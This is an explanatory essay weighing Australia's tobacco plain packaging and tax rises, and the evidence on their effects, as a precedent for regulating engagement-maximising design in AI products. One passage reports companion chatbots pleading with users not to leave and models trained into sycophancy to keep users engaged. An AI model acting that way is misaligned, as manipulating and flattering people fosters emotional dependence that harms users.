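# Tobacco plain packaging and price rises as a precedent for restricting engagement-maximising design in AI products

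## The Australian tobacco measures and the AI design rules compared with them

In December 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging for cigarettes. Packs could show the product name in a standard typeface on a standard colour, alongside health warnings, but no other branding. Between 2010 and 2020 the government also raised the national tobacco tax nine times, on top of routine indexation. Cigarettes stayed legal, but the government expected people to smoke less because the packs were uglier and the prices higher.

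Some legislators now want to restrict the features that keep people scrolling through a feed or talking to a chatbot, and tobacco regulation is an obvious place to look for a precedent. Whether it is a good one depends on whether people use a product less when a law makes it less attractive, and whether findings about cigarettes apply to software.

### What the packaging law required

The Australian Parliament's *Tobacco Plain Packaging Act 2011* required a cigarette pack to be a rigid cardboard box with rectangular sides that met at right angles, opening only by a flip-top lid hinged at the back. It banned logos, embossing, bevelled edges and coloured glue. Inside and out, the box had to be matt and drab dark brown unless regulations named another colour. The brand name could appear once each on the front, top and bottom, on a single line. On the front it had to sit in the middle of the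 space below the health warning, with the name of the variant (menthol, for instance) directly underneath. Regulations dealt with the lettering. Packs could not contain leaflets, make a noise, give off a scent or change their look after sale, and the cigarettes themselves could not carry a trade mark.

Australia's plain tobacco packs are brown because of market research. According to the Australian Government's *Post-Implementation Review* (2016), the research company GfK Bluemoon tested colours, fonts and layouts to find the design that would be least attractive, seem most harmful and draw the most attention to the warnings.

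The law took effect in two stages. From 1 October 2012 nobody could manufacture or package tobacco for Australian shops in anything but plain packs, and from 1 December 2012 nobody could sell it in anything else. The Australian Parliament's *Tobacco Plain Packaging Bill 2011 Explanatory Memorandum* (2011) records that retailers had asked for such a gap so that they could clear their branded stock. Australia also introduced larger, updated graphic health warnings on 1 December. Because plain packaging and the new warnings (together, the 2012 packaging changes) became compulsory on the same day, a study of Australian smoking can measure their combined effect much more easily than the effect of either alone.

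Under section 3 of the Act, plain packs were meant to reduce the appeal of tobacco, make the health warnings more effective, and reduce the pack's ability to mislead people about the harm. Many smokers inferred from a pack's design that some cigarettes were safer than others. The Australian Parliament hoped these changes would keep people from starting, help smokers quit, prevent relapse and reduce exposure to smoke. Its memorandum describes the broad health objectives as achievable only in combination with other tobacco control measures.

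Australia regulated cigarette packs mostly because little other tobacco marketing was left to regulate. The Centre for Independent Studies (2025), a think tank critical of Australia's tobacco tax, dates the ban on television and radio advertising to 1976 and the bans on print advertising and sponsorship to the 1980s and early 1990s. A federal law of 1992 prohibited almost every remaining form of promotion but exempted words and symbols on the product and its packaging. The states had also restricted or banned the display of cigarettes in shops. Tobacco companies understood that these restrictions made the pack more valuable to them. In a 1994 presentation that the Australian Government cites, Philip Morris described packaging, in the absence of other marketing, as "the sole communicator of our brand essence". In a 2001 brief, British American Tobacco called for packs with a modern, youthful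 image that would appeal to smokers under 30.

Another worry was that progress was slowing. The share of Australians who smoked at least weekly fell by 2.1 percentage points between 2001 and 2004, but by 1.1 points between 2004 and 2007. In 2010, 15.1% of people aged 14 and over still smoked every day.

A new law replaced the 2011 Act on 1 April 2024 (Australian Department of Health, *New legislation for tobacco and other products*), and all tobacco on sale has had to comply with it since 1 July 2025 (Australian Department of Health, *Changes to tobacco products in 2025*, 2025). The new law keeps plain packaging and also covers the cigarette itself. It restricts additives that increase appeal, regulates flavour beads and standardises the size of the stick.

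### The tax rises

Most of the price of an Australian cigarette is tax, and most of that tax is excise, a fixed sum charged per cigarette or by weight of tobacco. The timetable below comes from *What tobacco taxes apply in Australia?* (Bayly and Scollo, 2019), a reference chapter that Cancer Council Victoria keeps up to date.

| Date | Rise in excise, apart from indexation |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2010 | 25% |
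| 1 December 2013 | 12.5% |
| 1 September of each year from 2014 to 2020 | 12.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | none |
| 1 September of 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 5% |

Eight rises of 12.5% together multiply the tax by about 2.6. The tax is also indexed, to consumer prices until 2014 and to average earnings since then. With both kinds of increase, the excise on one cigarette went from 35 cents in September 2012 to $1.10 in September 2020. After adjustment for inflation, a popular brand cost 3.3 times its 1940 price just before the April 2010 rise, and 8.5 times its 1940 price in 2021.

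Because the Australian tobacco excise is a fixed sum, it makes up a larger share of the price of cheap brands. Bayly and Scollo put it at 73.9% of the price of a typical budget pack and 51.0% of the price of a premium one. For years the government also taxed loose tobacco lightly, because it assumed that a hand-rolled cigarette contained 0.8 grams when Australian smokers used about 0.5 grams. Smokers could therefore avoid part of the tax by rolling their own. From 2017 the government lowered the assumed weight in steps to close the gap. Switching to loose tobacco is a small case of substitution, a move from the restricted product to another that meets the same want.

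The government announced the 2010 tax rise and its plan for plain packaging on the same day. The next big rise came exactly a year after plain packs became compulsory in shops. Tobacco tax rose only through indexation during that year, but a year is a short time to see the effect of a measure that the government expected to work gradually.

### Engagement-maximising design in AI products

Engagement is how often, how long and how intensely people use a product, as its maker measures it. Engagement-maximising design is any feature or model-training choice that a company adopts because it increases engagement. The motive is often advertising, because people who spend more time on a product see more advertisements.

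The ranked feed with autoplay is the most familiar example. An algorithm chooses the next video by predicting what the user will watch, and autoplay starts it before the user decides to continue. *The “Big” Blueprint*, a Stanford University paper on social media by Moses, lists both features among those that New Mexico challenged in its lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The list also includes infinite scroll, public like counts and posts that disappear after a time.

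Makers of companion chatbots have other ways to keep people using their products. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company builds, or that people use, for a continuing personal relationship. Replika is one, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT becomes one when a user treats it as a friend. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, gives an example from work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School. When the user tries to leave, the bot responds: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Training can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree too readily, which makes people feel validated and gives them a reason to come back. Bernstein identifies the danger as emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for emotional support to a degree that harms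 the user or displaces other people.

Memory is a less obvious case. Many chatbots can carry what a user tells them from one conversation to the next, and Bernstein counts this among the features that make a bot seem human, along with a human voice and an invented life story. If memory is on from the first day and the user has to find a switch to turn it off, it is on by default. A rule about defaults can be very mild, because it can leave the feature available and require only that it start switched off.

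The AI design rules all change the product itself. In that respect they resemble Australia's newer tobacco law more than its 2011 plain packaging Act.

### Who compares AI products with tobacco

Moses makes the comparison most directly, though for social media rather than chatbots. It was prompted by a wave of lawsuits in October 2023, in which 42 attorneys general accused Meta of addicting and harming young people, much as their predecessors had pursued tobacco companies in the 1990s. Moses finds parallels, such as the pursuit of young customers and public denial of harms that companies privately acknowledged. But cigarettes cause cancer and have no known benefit to society, while social media does some people good and its harms are harder to measure. Moses concludes that lawmakers should adapt parts of tobacco law under a new agency: age limits, limits on advertising to the young, warning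 labels and public education. Moses draws on American law, above all the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, and does not propose borrowing plain packaging or tax.

Bernstein also wants to treat companion chatbots as a public health problem, but uses the regulation of drugs, medical devices and cars as the model. Companies would have to show that a bot is safe before launch, and regulators could recall unsafe ones. Bernstein mentions smoking only to cite an estimate that a lack of social connection does about as much damage as fifteen cigarettes a day. But one of Bernstein's arguments would apply equally to plain packaging, which removed the logos from all cigarette brands in Australia at the same time. The argument is that a company that makes its product less addictive loses users to rivals that don't, so no company will go first, but a rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage.

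Ambrose (2026) raises the objection in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. American states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, and Ambrose complains that many copy remedies that did not work for social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and outright bans. Ambrose also advises against warning labels, which Moses would borrow from tobacco law, legal time limits and talk of "addiction". But Ambrose does not oppose all changes to chatbot design, and speaks well of a Senate bill that would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and push notifications. Much of this disagreement is about who should control such features.

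### From a rule to less harm

A rule that works by making a product less attractive depends on four successive steps: the rule changes the product, the product loses appeal, people use it less, and harm falls. Every study of plain packs or of feeds without autoplay provides evidence on one or more of these steps, but readers can easily mistake evidence on one step for evidence on the next.

Any step in this chain can fail. A company may comply with the wording of a rule but rebuild the appeal in another part of the product. People may find a product dull or ugly but use it just as much, which is a concern with anything addictive. Or they may switch to a cheaper brand, an illegal pack or another app, so that use of the restricted product falls without reducing the harm.

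Before 2012, the evidence for plain packaging was strongest on whether it made tobacco less appealing. Cancer Council Victoria had reviewed 24 experimental studies of its likely impact, and research linked lower appeal to stronger intentions to quit and weaker intentions to start. To argue that lower appeal would reduce actual smoking, the Australian Government relied heavily on decades of research into tobacco advertising. That inference was reasonable, but no country had yet introduced plain packaging, so its effect on smoking had not been observed.

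A tax rise reduces smoking without making cigarettes less appealing, so even good evidence that it works lends only indirect support to a rule about design. The link between use and harm also differs. Virtually all smoking does damage, so less smoking means less harm. For chatbots, that link needs separate proof, since research that Bernstein cites found some advantages in moderate use and more loneliness with heavy, long-term use.

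Researchers test the steps with three main kinds of study. One is the before-after study, which compares the same population before and after a measure, with statistical controls for other changes. In the Australian Government's review, a study of this kind found that average smoking prevalence, the share of the population that smokes, fell from 19.4% in the 34 months before plain packs to 17.2% in the 34 months after. The analysis attributed about a quarter of the fall to the 2012 packaging changes. That estimate depends on how well the controls account for the tax rises of December 2013 and September 2014, which also took place in the later period.

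Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that adopted the measure with the change in a place that did not. Suppose that smoking falls by 3 percentage points in a country with plain packs, and by 2 points over the same years in a neighbour that keeps branded ones. The estimated effect of plain packs is then a fall of 1 point. This estimate is correct only if smoking would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the measure.

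A randomised trial assigns people by chance to different conditions, such as a feed with autoplay and a feed without it, so that any systematic difference in outcome comes from the condition. A software company can run one by changing a setting for half its accounts, which is far easier than supplying half a country's smokers with different packs for several years. But such a trial usually leaves the rest of the market unchanged, so it cannot show what companies would do if a law bound them all.

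Some worthwhile effects are also too small for a national survey to detect. The Australian Government estimated the cost of plain packaging to industry at $73.87 million, and calculated that a fall in smoking prevalence of 0.07 percentage points, spread over ten years, would be worth $273 million. Australia's main household survey on drugs and tobacco had about 24,000 respondents in 2013. Even with ideal sampling, a survey of that size has a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way for a smoking rate of 15%, which is roughly six times the fall in that calculation.

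## Surveys and field observation of plain packs, and how tobacco companies adapted

### Experiments with plain packs

Researchers tested plain packs on volunteers for years before Australia required them. They typically showed people pictures of branded and unbranded packs and asked which looked more attractive, which held better-tasting cigarettes and which would do more harm. Stead, Moodie and colleagues reviewed 25 quantitative studies in *Is Consumer Response to Plain/Standardised Tobacco Packaging Consistent ...?* (2013) and found that people consistently rated plain packs as less appealing. They expected the cigarettes to be poorer quality and taste worse, and they thought less of the sort of person who would smoke them. Results on health warnings were more mixed, although people tended to notice and remember warnings better on a plain pack.

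A few experimenters offered people cigarettes instead of asking for opinions. *Tobacco packaging design for reducing tobacco use* (McNeill, Gravely and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, describes several of these tests. In Brazil, 640 young women could choose a pack, believing they would receive it. About 40% chose a branded pack, 12.5% chose a plain one and the rest declined. In Britain, researchers offered one group of young women four branded packs and another group the same four brands in plain packs. In the branded group 51.8% accepted a pack, compared with 44.6% in the plain group.

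The British study design is closer to a packaging law, which removes the branded alternative. People preferred branded packs by about three to one when they could have either kind, but acceptance fell by only about a seventh when they could get only plain packs.

Two other British experiments had smokers use plain packs in daily life. In one, 187 young women smoked from plain packs for a week and from their own packs for another week. By their own count, they smoked slightly less from the plain packs, at 14.9 cigarettes a day instead of 15.5 in midweek and 15.7 instead of 16.7 at the weekend. *Effects of first exposure to plain cigarette packaging on smoking behaviour and attitudes* (Maynard, Leonards and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial with 128 daily smokers. For 24 hours, half smoked their usual British brand and half smoked a closely matched Australian brand from a plain pack.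 The plain-pack group enjoyed smoking less and kept the pack out of sight more often. But over the day they inhaled about as much smoke as the other group, and they smoked 10.3 cigarettes on average against 10.9, a difference that could easily be chance.

Regular smokers also seem to respond less to pack design than other people do. When researchers tracked the eye movements of 43 adults, non-smokers and weekly smokers looked at the health warning more on plain packs than on branded ones, but daily smokers did not. In another test, 30 regular smokers looked at the branded part of the pack more than at the warning. They looked at the blank space when the experimenters removed even the brand name. McNeill and colleagues report the researchers' explanation that regular smokers like the branding and actively avoid the warnings.

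Small design details affected how people saw plain packs. In one British experiment, adult smokers thought white plain packs less harmful than the branded originals, and adding a word such as "smooth" or "gold" to the name made a plain pack more attractive. In another experiment, people preferred packs with rounded or bevelled edges. The Australian Parliament regulated the colour and shape of packs in 2011 but did not restrict such words in product names.

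### The Cochrane review

McNeill and colleagues found 51 studies published up to January 2016, with about 800,000 participants in total, but about 700,000 of those came from a single analysis of smoking prevalence in Australia. Only five studies measured prevalence or how much people smoked, and none measured whether people took up smoking, quit successfully or relapsed. Forty-five studies measured perceptions and attitudes, and their most consistent finding was that plain packs were less appealing.

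The reviewers graded their confidence in the main results on a four-step scale:

| Outcome | Main finding | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking prevalence | a small fall in the one study that measured it | low |
| Attempts to quit | a rise in Australia | low |
| Cigarettes smoked | mixed results from four studies | very low |
| Starting, quitting for good, relapse | no studies | none |

Under this grading system, observational evidence starts at "low" because people were not randomly assigned to conditions. Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to plain packs, so a low rating partly reflects the limits of studying this subject. McNeill and colleagues could have marked the prevalence evidence down further, since Australia enlarged its warnings at the same time. They decided against it, partly because the studies of appeal supplied a plausible reason for smoking to fall. That choice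 is defensible, but the good evidence on appeal already supports the rating for smoking, so treating it as separate support would count it twice.

### What smokers said about the new packs

A national survey of Australian smokers' reactions began in April 2012, six months before the first plain packs appeared. In *Australian adult smokers’ responses to plain packaging with larger graphic health warnings*, Wakefield, Coomber and colleagues (2015) analysed telephone interviews with 7,175 cigarette smokers, about 100 a week. They compared answers from before October 2012 with those from the first full year of plain packs, December 2012 to November 2013, adjusting for age, sex, education, level of addiction, antismoking advertising and price changes. The last interviews took place just before the tax rise of December 2013.

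| Smokers who ... | Before | First year |
|---|---|---|
| disliked the look of their pack | 58.6% | 85.0% |
| rated their cigarettes as lower in quality than a year ago | 14.0% | 26.6% |
| found them less satisfying than a year ago | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| noticed the warning before anything else on the pack | 34.0% | 67.7% |
| said the warnings made them much more motivated to quit | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| had repeatedly hidden their pack, or used another container, in the past month | 17.1% | 23.1% |
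| believed that brands do not differ in harm | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| believed that variants of a brand do not differ in strength | 5.3% | 6.1% |

All these changes are statistically significant except the last. Most smokers disliked their packs even before the law, when branded packs already carried graphic warnings. The 2012 packaging changes greatly altered smokers' opinions of the pack. They also altered opinions of the cigarettes to a lesser extent, even though manufacturers had assured customers that the cigarettes would stay the same. Young adults' opinions changed most. The share of smokers aged 18 to 29 who thought quality had dropped rose from 10.2% to 29.3%, compared with a rise from 17.3% to 27.2% among those aged 50 to 69.

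The Australian health department paid for the survey, and Wakefield sat on the committee that advised the department on research for the law. Tobacco companies have attacked this research and commissioned critiques of it. However, a rise of 26 percentage points in dislike is hard to attribute to the sponsor, and researchers found an even larger rise in England.

The ITC Project's *Standardised Packaging for Tobacco Products in England* (2020) reports that the share of English smokers who did not like the look of their pack "at all" rose from 16% in 2016, before the British law took full effect, to 53% in 2018. The project surveys smokers in 29 countries, and its English sample included more than 4,000 adults. When it asked the same question in Australia, 70% disliked their pack in both 2016 and 2018, according to Greenhalgh and Scollo's *11A.9 Real-world research on the effects of plain packaging*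 (2019). In 2018 the figure was 25% in Canada and 8% in the United States, neither of which had plain packs. The drop from the 85% that Wakefield and colleagues found in Australia in 2013 to the ITC Project's 70% in 2016 is not evidence of a decline, because Wakefield and colleagues counted everyone who disagreed with a statement that they liked their pack, while the ITC Project counted only people who did not like it at all.

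### Separating plain packs from larger warnings

England, like Australia, introduced plain packs and larger warnings together. Before the change, British packs had a text warning on 43% of the front and a picture warning on 53% of the back. Afterwards, a combined picture and text warning covered 65% of each side. The share of English smokers who noticed the warning first increased from 24% to 52%, but those figures alone cannot show whether the larger warning or the plain background caused the increase.

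Norway provides a useful comparison because its packs had warnings of the same size as the old British ones, and it kept them when it introduced plain packaging. In surveys, smokers in the United Kingdom noticed, thought about and acted on the warnings more than before, but smokers in Norway did not. Canada also kept its existing warnings, which dated from 2012 and already covered 75% of the front and back, and they did not become more effective when it introduced plain packs. However, the share of Canadian smokers who disliked their packs rose from 29% in 2018 to 45% in 2020.

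Germany, Greece, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Spain enlarged their warnings but let packs keep their branding. Greenhalgh and Scollo report that dislike of the pack and noticing of the warnings both increased more in England than in these six countries.

The comparisons suggest that plain packaging lowers appeal by itself. It also seems to make new warnings more noticeable, but it does little for warnings that smokers have seen for years. The countries differ in other ways, such as how long smokers had already seen the warnings, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would give. Still, some of the reaction in Australia, particularly to the warnings, would probably not have occurred with plain packs alone.

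### Quitline calls and attempts to quit

Calling a helpline is closer to giving up smoking than expressing an opinion about a pack, and researchers can count calls without asking anyone to remember or explain what they did. Young, Stacey and colleagues (2014), in *Association between tobacco plain packaging and Quitline calls*, used weekly records from Quitline, a free service for people who want to stop smoking, covering New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. Calls rose 78%, from 363 in the week before plain packs began to appear to a peak of 651 four weeks after they appeared. The researchers adjusted for antismoking advertising, the cost of cigarettes, the number of smokers and the usual increase in calls at New Year.

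They then compared this with the introduction of graphic warnings in 2006, which produced a slightly larger jump in calls, of 84%. But the number of extra calls then fell each week to 40% of the previous week's number, compared with 86% after the 2012 packaging changes. At those rates, the extra calls from the peak onwards add up to about 2,000 for 2012 and about 1,300 for 2006, even though far more people were calling Quitline in 2006 to begin with.

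Greenhalgh and Scollo describe calls to the Quitline as elevated for six months, which is also as long as the data ran, but the increase shrank throughout that time. Each week's extra calls were 86% of the previous week's, so they halved roughly every four and a half weeks, and only about ten of the 288 extra weekly calls at the peak would have remained by the end of March 2013. The Quitline number was printed on the packs, and Young and colleagues point out that it may have stood out more once the logos had gone, which could explain part of the rise. They could not separate the effect of plain packs from that of the larger warnings.

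Surveys of attempts to quit point in the same direction, but their results fluctuate. McNeill and colleagues describe a study of 5,441 adult smokers. Before the change, 20.2% had tried to quit in the past month, and a year after it, 26.6% had. In between, the figure rose to 25.5% early in the changeover and fell to 17.4% later in it, so a study that ended at that point would have found no benefit.

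Researchers in Australia also followed smokers over a month. Those who at first found their packs less appealing and the warnings more effective were more likely, by the end of the month, to hide the pack, stub out a cigarette early or try to quit. This is the most direct survey evidence for a link between appeal and behaviour. It does not establish which comes first, because a smoker who already wants to quit may well start to dislike the pack.

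### Packs on cafe tables

Other researchers visited outdoor cafe strips in Australia before the 2012 packaging changes, a few months after and a year after, and counted customers, smokers and packs. The figures below, reported by McNeill and colleagues, come from the study that covered all three periods.

| Observation | Before | A few months after | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers who were smoking | 8.4% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
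| packs lying face up | 85.2% | 74.0% | 85.7% |
| packs hidden under a phone, wallet or other object | 4.0% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| packs in a separate case | 1.2% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

Visible packs per customer also fell, by 15% in the first few months. Packs per smoker did not change over that period, so the fall was mainly due to fewer people smoking at the tables. Nobody knows whether the other smokers had quit or were smoking elsewhere.

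Smokers hid their packs only temporarily. This does not fit well with the telephone survey, in which the share of smokers who said they hid their packs stayed higher for the whole year. The two measures differ because an observer cannot see a pack that stays in a pocket. But people may also have remembered how they felt about the new packs better than what they did with them. Greenhalgh and Scollo report that two years after the change, the reductions in smoking and in displayed packs lasted only at cafes where children were present.

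### Teenagers

Researchers surveyed Australian secondary students in 2011, before plain packaging, and in 2013, 2014 and 2017. In 2013, students found the packs less appealing than in 2011 but did not read, think about or talk about the warnings more, so the loss of appeal seems to have been the main change for this group. In 2017, they were still more negative about packs than in 2011. They also had a lower opinion of individual brands and saw those brands' smokers as less "cool".

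The share of Australian students who had never smoked and were certain they would not smoke in the next year was higher in 2013, 2014 and 2017 than in 2011. Between 2011 and 2017, the shares who had experimented with cigarettes or smoked in the past month fell. But by 2017 the government had also raised tobacco tax steeply at least four times. Price rises are less likely to explain the changes between 2011 and 2013, when prices hardly rose in real terms. Even for those years, the surveys had no comparison group of Australian teenagers who still saw branded packs, so teenage smoking might have fallen anyway.

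### What faded, and what surveys cannot show

Smokers continued to dislike plain packs, but several of their other reactions weakened. In the Australian telephone survey, the share of smokers who said the warnings made them much more motivated to quit rose sharply at first but was only slightly above its old level by the end of the first year. In the United Kingdom, researchers questioned smokers before the change and again four to six months and two years after it. At two years, smokers still thought their cigarettes less appealing and worse value than before the law, but fewer thought so than at four to six months. Greenhalgh and Scollo suggest that people had grown used to the packs, or that companies had found new ways to make the product attractive.

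Wakefield and colleagues asked smokers whether their pack was less appealing than a year earlier, and the share who agreed slipped during 2013. The decline is probably due to the question's wording, not a weakening effect of plain packs. By late 2013 many smokers were comparing one plain pack with another, so the question no longer measured how plain packs compared with branded ones.

The effects of plain packaging could also grow over time. McNeill and colleagues cite earlier research on tobacco marketing which suggests that brand associations weaken over years, and that restrictions work partly because new groups of teenagers never form those associations. A 2013 survey of adult smokers would not capture these effects.

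Surveys of smokers also miss people who have quit. In a series of Australian surveys of 8,811 smokers, daily smokers smoked about 15 cigarettes a day before, during and after the change to plain packs. The new packs may have had no effect, or some people may have quit while the rest smoked as before. Only a survey of the whole population can show which happened. The stable figure of 15 cigarettes is also a reason not to treat 85% dislike as a measure of how much less people smoke, since most people who disliked their packs kept buying them.

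### How tobacco companies adapted

Tobacco companies obeyed the packaging rules but adapted in ways the rules still allowed. The ITC Project reports that 97% of cigarette packs in Britain complied within a month of the final deadline. Britain had given shops a year to sell their old stock, compared with two months in Australia. Companies used the start of that year to launch new branded packs, names and designs, and mostly held back the plain packs until later.

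Smokers had learned to tell the variants of a brand apart by pack colour, and to expect a milder smoke from lighter colours. Once every pack was brown, the easiest substitute was to put the colour into the variant's name. Wakefield and colleagues report that in Australia "Dunhill Distinct" became "Dunhill Distinct Blue" and "Pall Mall Blue" became "Pall Mall Rich Blue". By early 2020, none of the countries with plain packaging had restricted colour words in names. Colour names may help to explain why hardly any Australian smokers came to believe that variants were equally strong, although the feel of the smoke probably also plays a part. Teenagers in 2017 were less likely than in 2011 to say that brands differed in harm, but they were also less sure, and Greenhalgh and Scollo suspect that the many new products and names had confused them.

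Companies also used pack size to stand out. Australia and the United Kingdom both set a minimum of 20 cigarettes per pack but no maximum, and companies brought out larger packs and packs with unusual numbers of cigarettes. The ITC Project describes this as a form of marketing through price. New Zealand avoided much of the problem by allowing only packs of 20 or 25. The British rules also allowed slim packs and rounded or bevelled edges, the kind of shape people had preferred in experiments.

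In submissions to the Australian government in 2011, tobacco companies had predicted a different adaptation, in which smokers would switch from premium brands to cheap ones, prices would fall, and people would therefore smoke more. Philip Morris titled its submission "Commoditising tobacco products through plain packaging will harm public health".

More smokers did use cheap brands after the change, in line with the first part of the prediction, but researchers attributed this mainly to companies selling those brands more widely and in smaller, more affordable packs. How much plain packaging contributed is disputed.

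Recommended retail prices rose across the market after plain packaging began, although tobacco companies had predicted that prices would fall. Researchers who recorded the prices displayed in shops around Australia found that the most prominently advertised ones kept rising in the following months, even for the cheapest cigarettes. Smokers also reported paying more. The increase was largest for premium brands, whose prices should have fallen most if branding alone had kept them high. Continuing smokers did not report smoking more cigarettes than before.

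The feared price war did not happen, but companies found legal substitutes for some of the appeal they had lost. A rule for AI products that listed forbidden features, such as autoplay or pleas not to leave a conversation, would likewise let companies substitute any feature not on the list.

### Australia's second attempt

Other governments wrote tighter rules from the start. When Singapore switched to plain packs in July 2020, it also fixed the dimensions of the cigarette and allowed only plain cork or white filters, according to *Impact of standardized tobacco packaging on smoking-related behaviors and perceptions in Singapore*. Australia later replaced its 2011 Act with the Public Health (Tobacco and Other Products) Act 2023, which, together with its regulations, addresses many of the gaps that companies had used.

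The new law restricts brand and variant names that make a product sound attractive or less harmful. It requires cigarettes to come in packs of 20, which ends competition over pack sizes. It also bans menthol and sets rules for other additives, cigarettes and filters, so companies have less scope to make up for plain packs by making the product itself more appealing. Wakefield and colleagues had called for limits on names in 2015, ten years before the new rules applied to every product on sale.

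The government also now requires packs to contain an insert that encourages people to quit, whereas the 2011 Act had kept leaflets out. New graphic warnings replace the old ones, which is sensible given how little plain packs did for familiar warnings in Norway and Canada. Every cigarette now carries a printed health message too, so smokers can't avoid the messages by covering the pack or moving the cigarettes to another case.

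## Statistical studies of smoking and sales after plain packaging

Most Australian smokers disliked the new packs, but most of them kept buying cigarettes. To tell whether the 2012 packaging changes reduced smoking, researchers have to estimate how many people would have smoked without the changes. Smoking in Australia had been declining for years, so much of the dispute is about how fast it would have declined anyway.

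Australia's raw smoking figures can be used to argue either for or against an effect of plain packaging. In the country's main household survey on drugs and tobacco, the share of people who smoked every day fell from 15.1% in 2010 to 12.8% in 2013, which Greenhalgh and Scollo describe as a much larger fall than in earlier three-year periods. But plain packs had been compulsory for a year at most when people answered the 2013 survey, and the period had also begun with a 25% tax rise. Between 2013 and 2016, every legal pack was plain and the government raised tobacco tax by 12.5% at least three times, yet smoking did not fall overall, although it did fall among people aged 18 to 24 and among the most disadvantaged.

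### The Australian government's estimate

The Australian government relies on an estimate by Chipty (2016), an economist whom its health department hired. *Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure* used a survey by Roy Morgan Research, a market research company that asks about 4,500 Australians aged 14 and over each month whether they smoke. The company collected 794,750 responses between January 2001 and September 2015. Chipty left out October and November 2012, when shops were selling both branded and plain packs, and analysed the other 786,518 responses.

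The model estimates how likely each person was to smoke:

probability of smoking = Φ(a + b × month + c × packaging + other policies + personal characteristics)

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The personal characteristics include age, sex, education, income and employment. The term b × month is a straight-line trend that accounts for whatever else was gradually reducing smoking. The packaging variable is 0 before December 2012 and 1 afterwards. Four similar variables mark the graphic warnings of 2006 and the tax rises of April 2010, December 2013 and September 2014.

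Chipty then applied the fitted model twice to everyone in the survey from December 2012 onwards, once with the packaging variable at 1 and once with it at 0. Average predicted smoking prevalence was 17.21% with the 2012 packaging changes and 17.77% without them. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 0.55 percentage points, allowing for rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.095 to 1.01 points. That is about a quarter of the actual fall of 2.2 points. In the model, tax, the background trend and changes in the population account for the rest.

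Chipty (2016) calculated in *Addendum to Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure* that the estimate amounts to about 108,000 fewer smokers in a population of 19.3 million people aged 14 and over. The confidence interval runs from about 18,000 to 195,000 fewer smokers.

The estimate stays between 0.50 and 0.56 points when the model uses other starting dates for the policy. It also remains statistically significant when the model adjusts for the time of year or uses the amount of tax instead of a separate variable for each tax rise.

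However, no refinement of this model could separate the effect of plain packs from that of the larger warnings, because a variable for one would be identical to a variable for the other. Plain packs were also meant to work partly through the warnings, and that part of the effect is due to both measures.

The estimate also depends heavily on the straight-line trend. If plain packs reduced smoking gradually, the trend would include some of the reduction, and Chipty argues that 0.55 points is probably too low for this reason. But Chipty also observes that the decline in smoking seems to have sped up in later years. If something other than packaging or tax caused that, the estimate would include some of its effect and could be too high.

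The 2006 graphic warnings show how hard it is to separate a policy's effect from a trend. Smoking fell fairly quickly around the time they appeared, but Chipty could not detect a significant effect and suggests that it may have been counted as part of the trend.

Chipty also explains why any early effect should be small. If plain packs immediately cut the number of young people who start smoking by 20%, raised the number who quit by 20%, and changed nothing else, smoking prevalence in the whole population would be only 0.07 percentage points lower after one year and 0.18 points lower after three. This is because few people start or quit in any one year compared with the number who already smoke or never will.

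This example gives good reason to expect little from the first year's data. It also makes the main estimate look surprisingly large, because an average fall of 0.55 points over 34 months is three times the fall in the example after three full years. If the estimate is right, the 2012 packaging changes must also have led many adults to quit or kept them from relapsing. The rise in Quitline calls is consistent with some of this effect, although the rise faded within months.

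### The studies that Philip Morris paid for

Two years earlier, Philip Morris International had funded a study of the same survey and supplied the data on adults. Kaul and Wolf (2014), in *The (Possible) Effect of Plain Packaging on Smoking Prevalence in Australia*, had figures up to December 2013, which gave them 13 months of plain packs. They fitted a straight line to prevalence between July 2004 and November 2012:

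prevalence (%) = 25.23 − 0.045 × t

Here t is the number of the month, counting January 2001 as 1, so the line falls by 0.54 percentage points a year. Kaul and Wolf extended it to the end of 2013 and checked whether smoking prevalence was lower than the line predicted. Prevalence was below the line in seven of the 13 months and above it in six, averaging 0.16 points below. The only notable gap was in December 2012, when prevalence was about 1.6 points below the line, and that gap was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. They concluded that plain packaging had at most a very short-lived effect.

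Tobacco companies drew a stronger conclusion. *Refuting tobacco-industry funded research* (Diethelm and Farley, 2015) quotes Philip Morris telling the British government that if plain packs had really had an effect, "it would have been reflected in the data". That depends on the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Kaul and Wolf put their test's power at 85% for a fall of half a percentage point.

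But they achieved that power by making the test very easy to pass. They counted a large enough drop below the line in any one of 12 months as evidence of an effect. Each month had about a 5% chance of showing such a drop by luck, so the chance of at least one false positive was 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

OxyRomandie, a Swiss antismoking group, asked the University of Zurich, where Wolf worked, to withdraw this paper and a companion paper on teenagers. The university hired Jann, a sociologist from Bern with no ties to either side, to assess them. In *Methodological Report on Kaul and Wolf's Working Papers*, Jann (2015) found by simulation that a test for any unusually low month gives a false alarm between 45% and 65% of the time. A test with the normal 5% false-alarm rate would have detected a half-point fall only 56% of the time if the whole effect arrived at once, and 30% if it built up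 over the year.

Jann also estimated the effect on adults directly and found a fall of 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.69 points to a rise of 0.38. That interval includes both zero and the 0.55-point fall that Chipty later found, so Philip Morris's data were compatible with plain packaging having no effect or having the effect that the Australian government claims.

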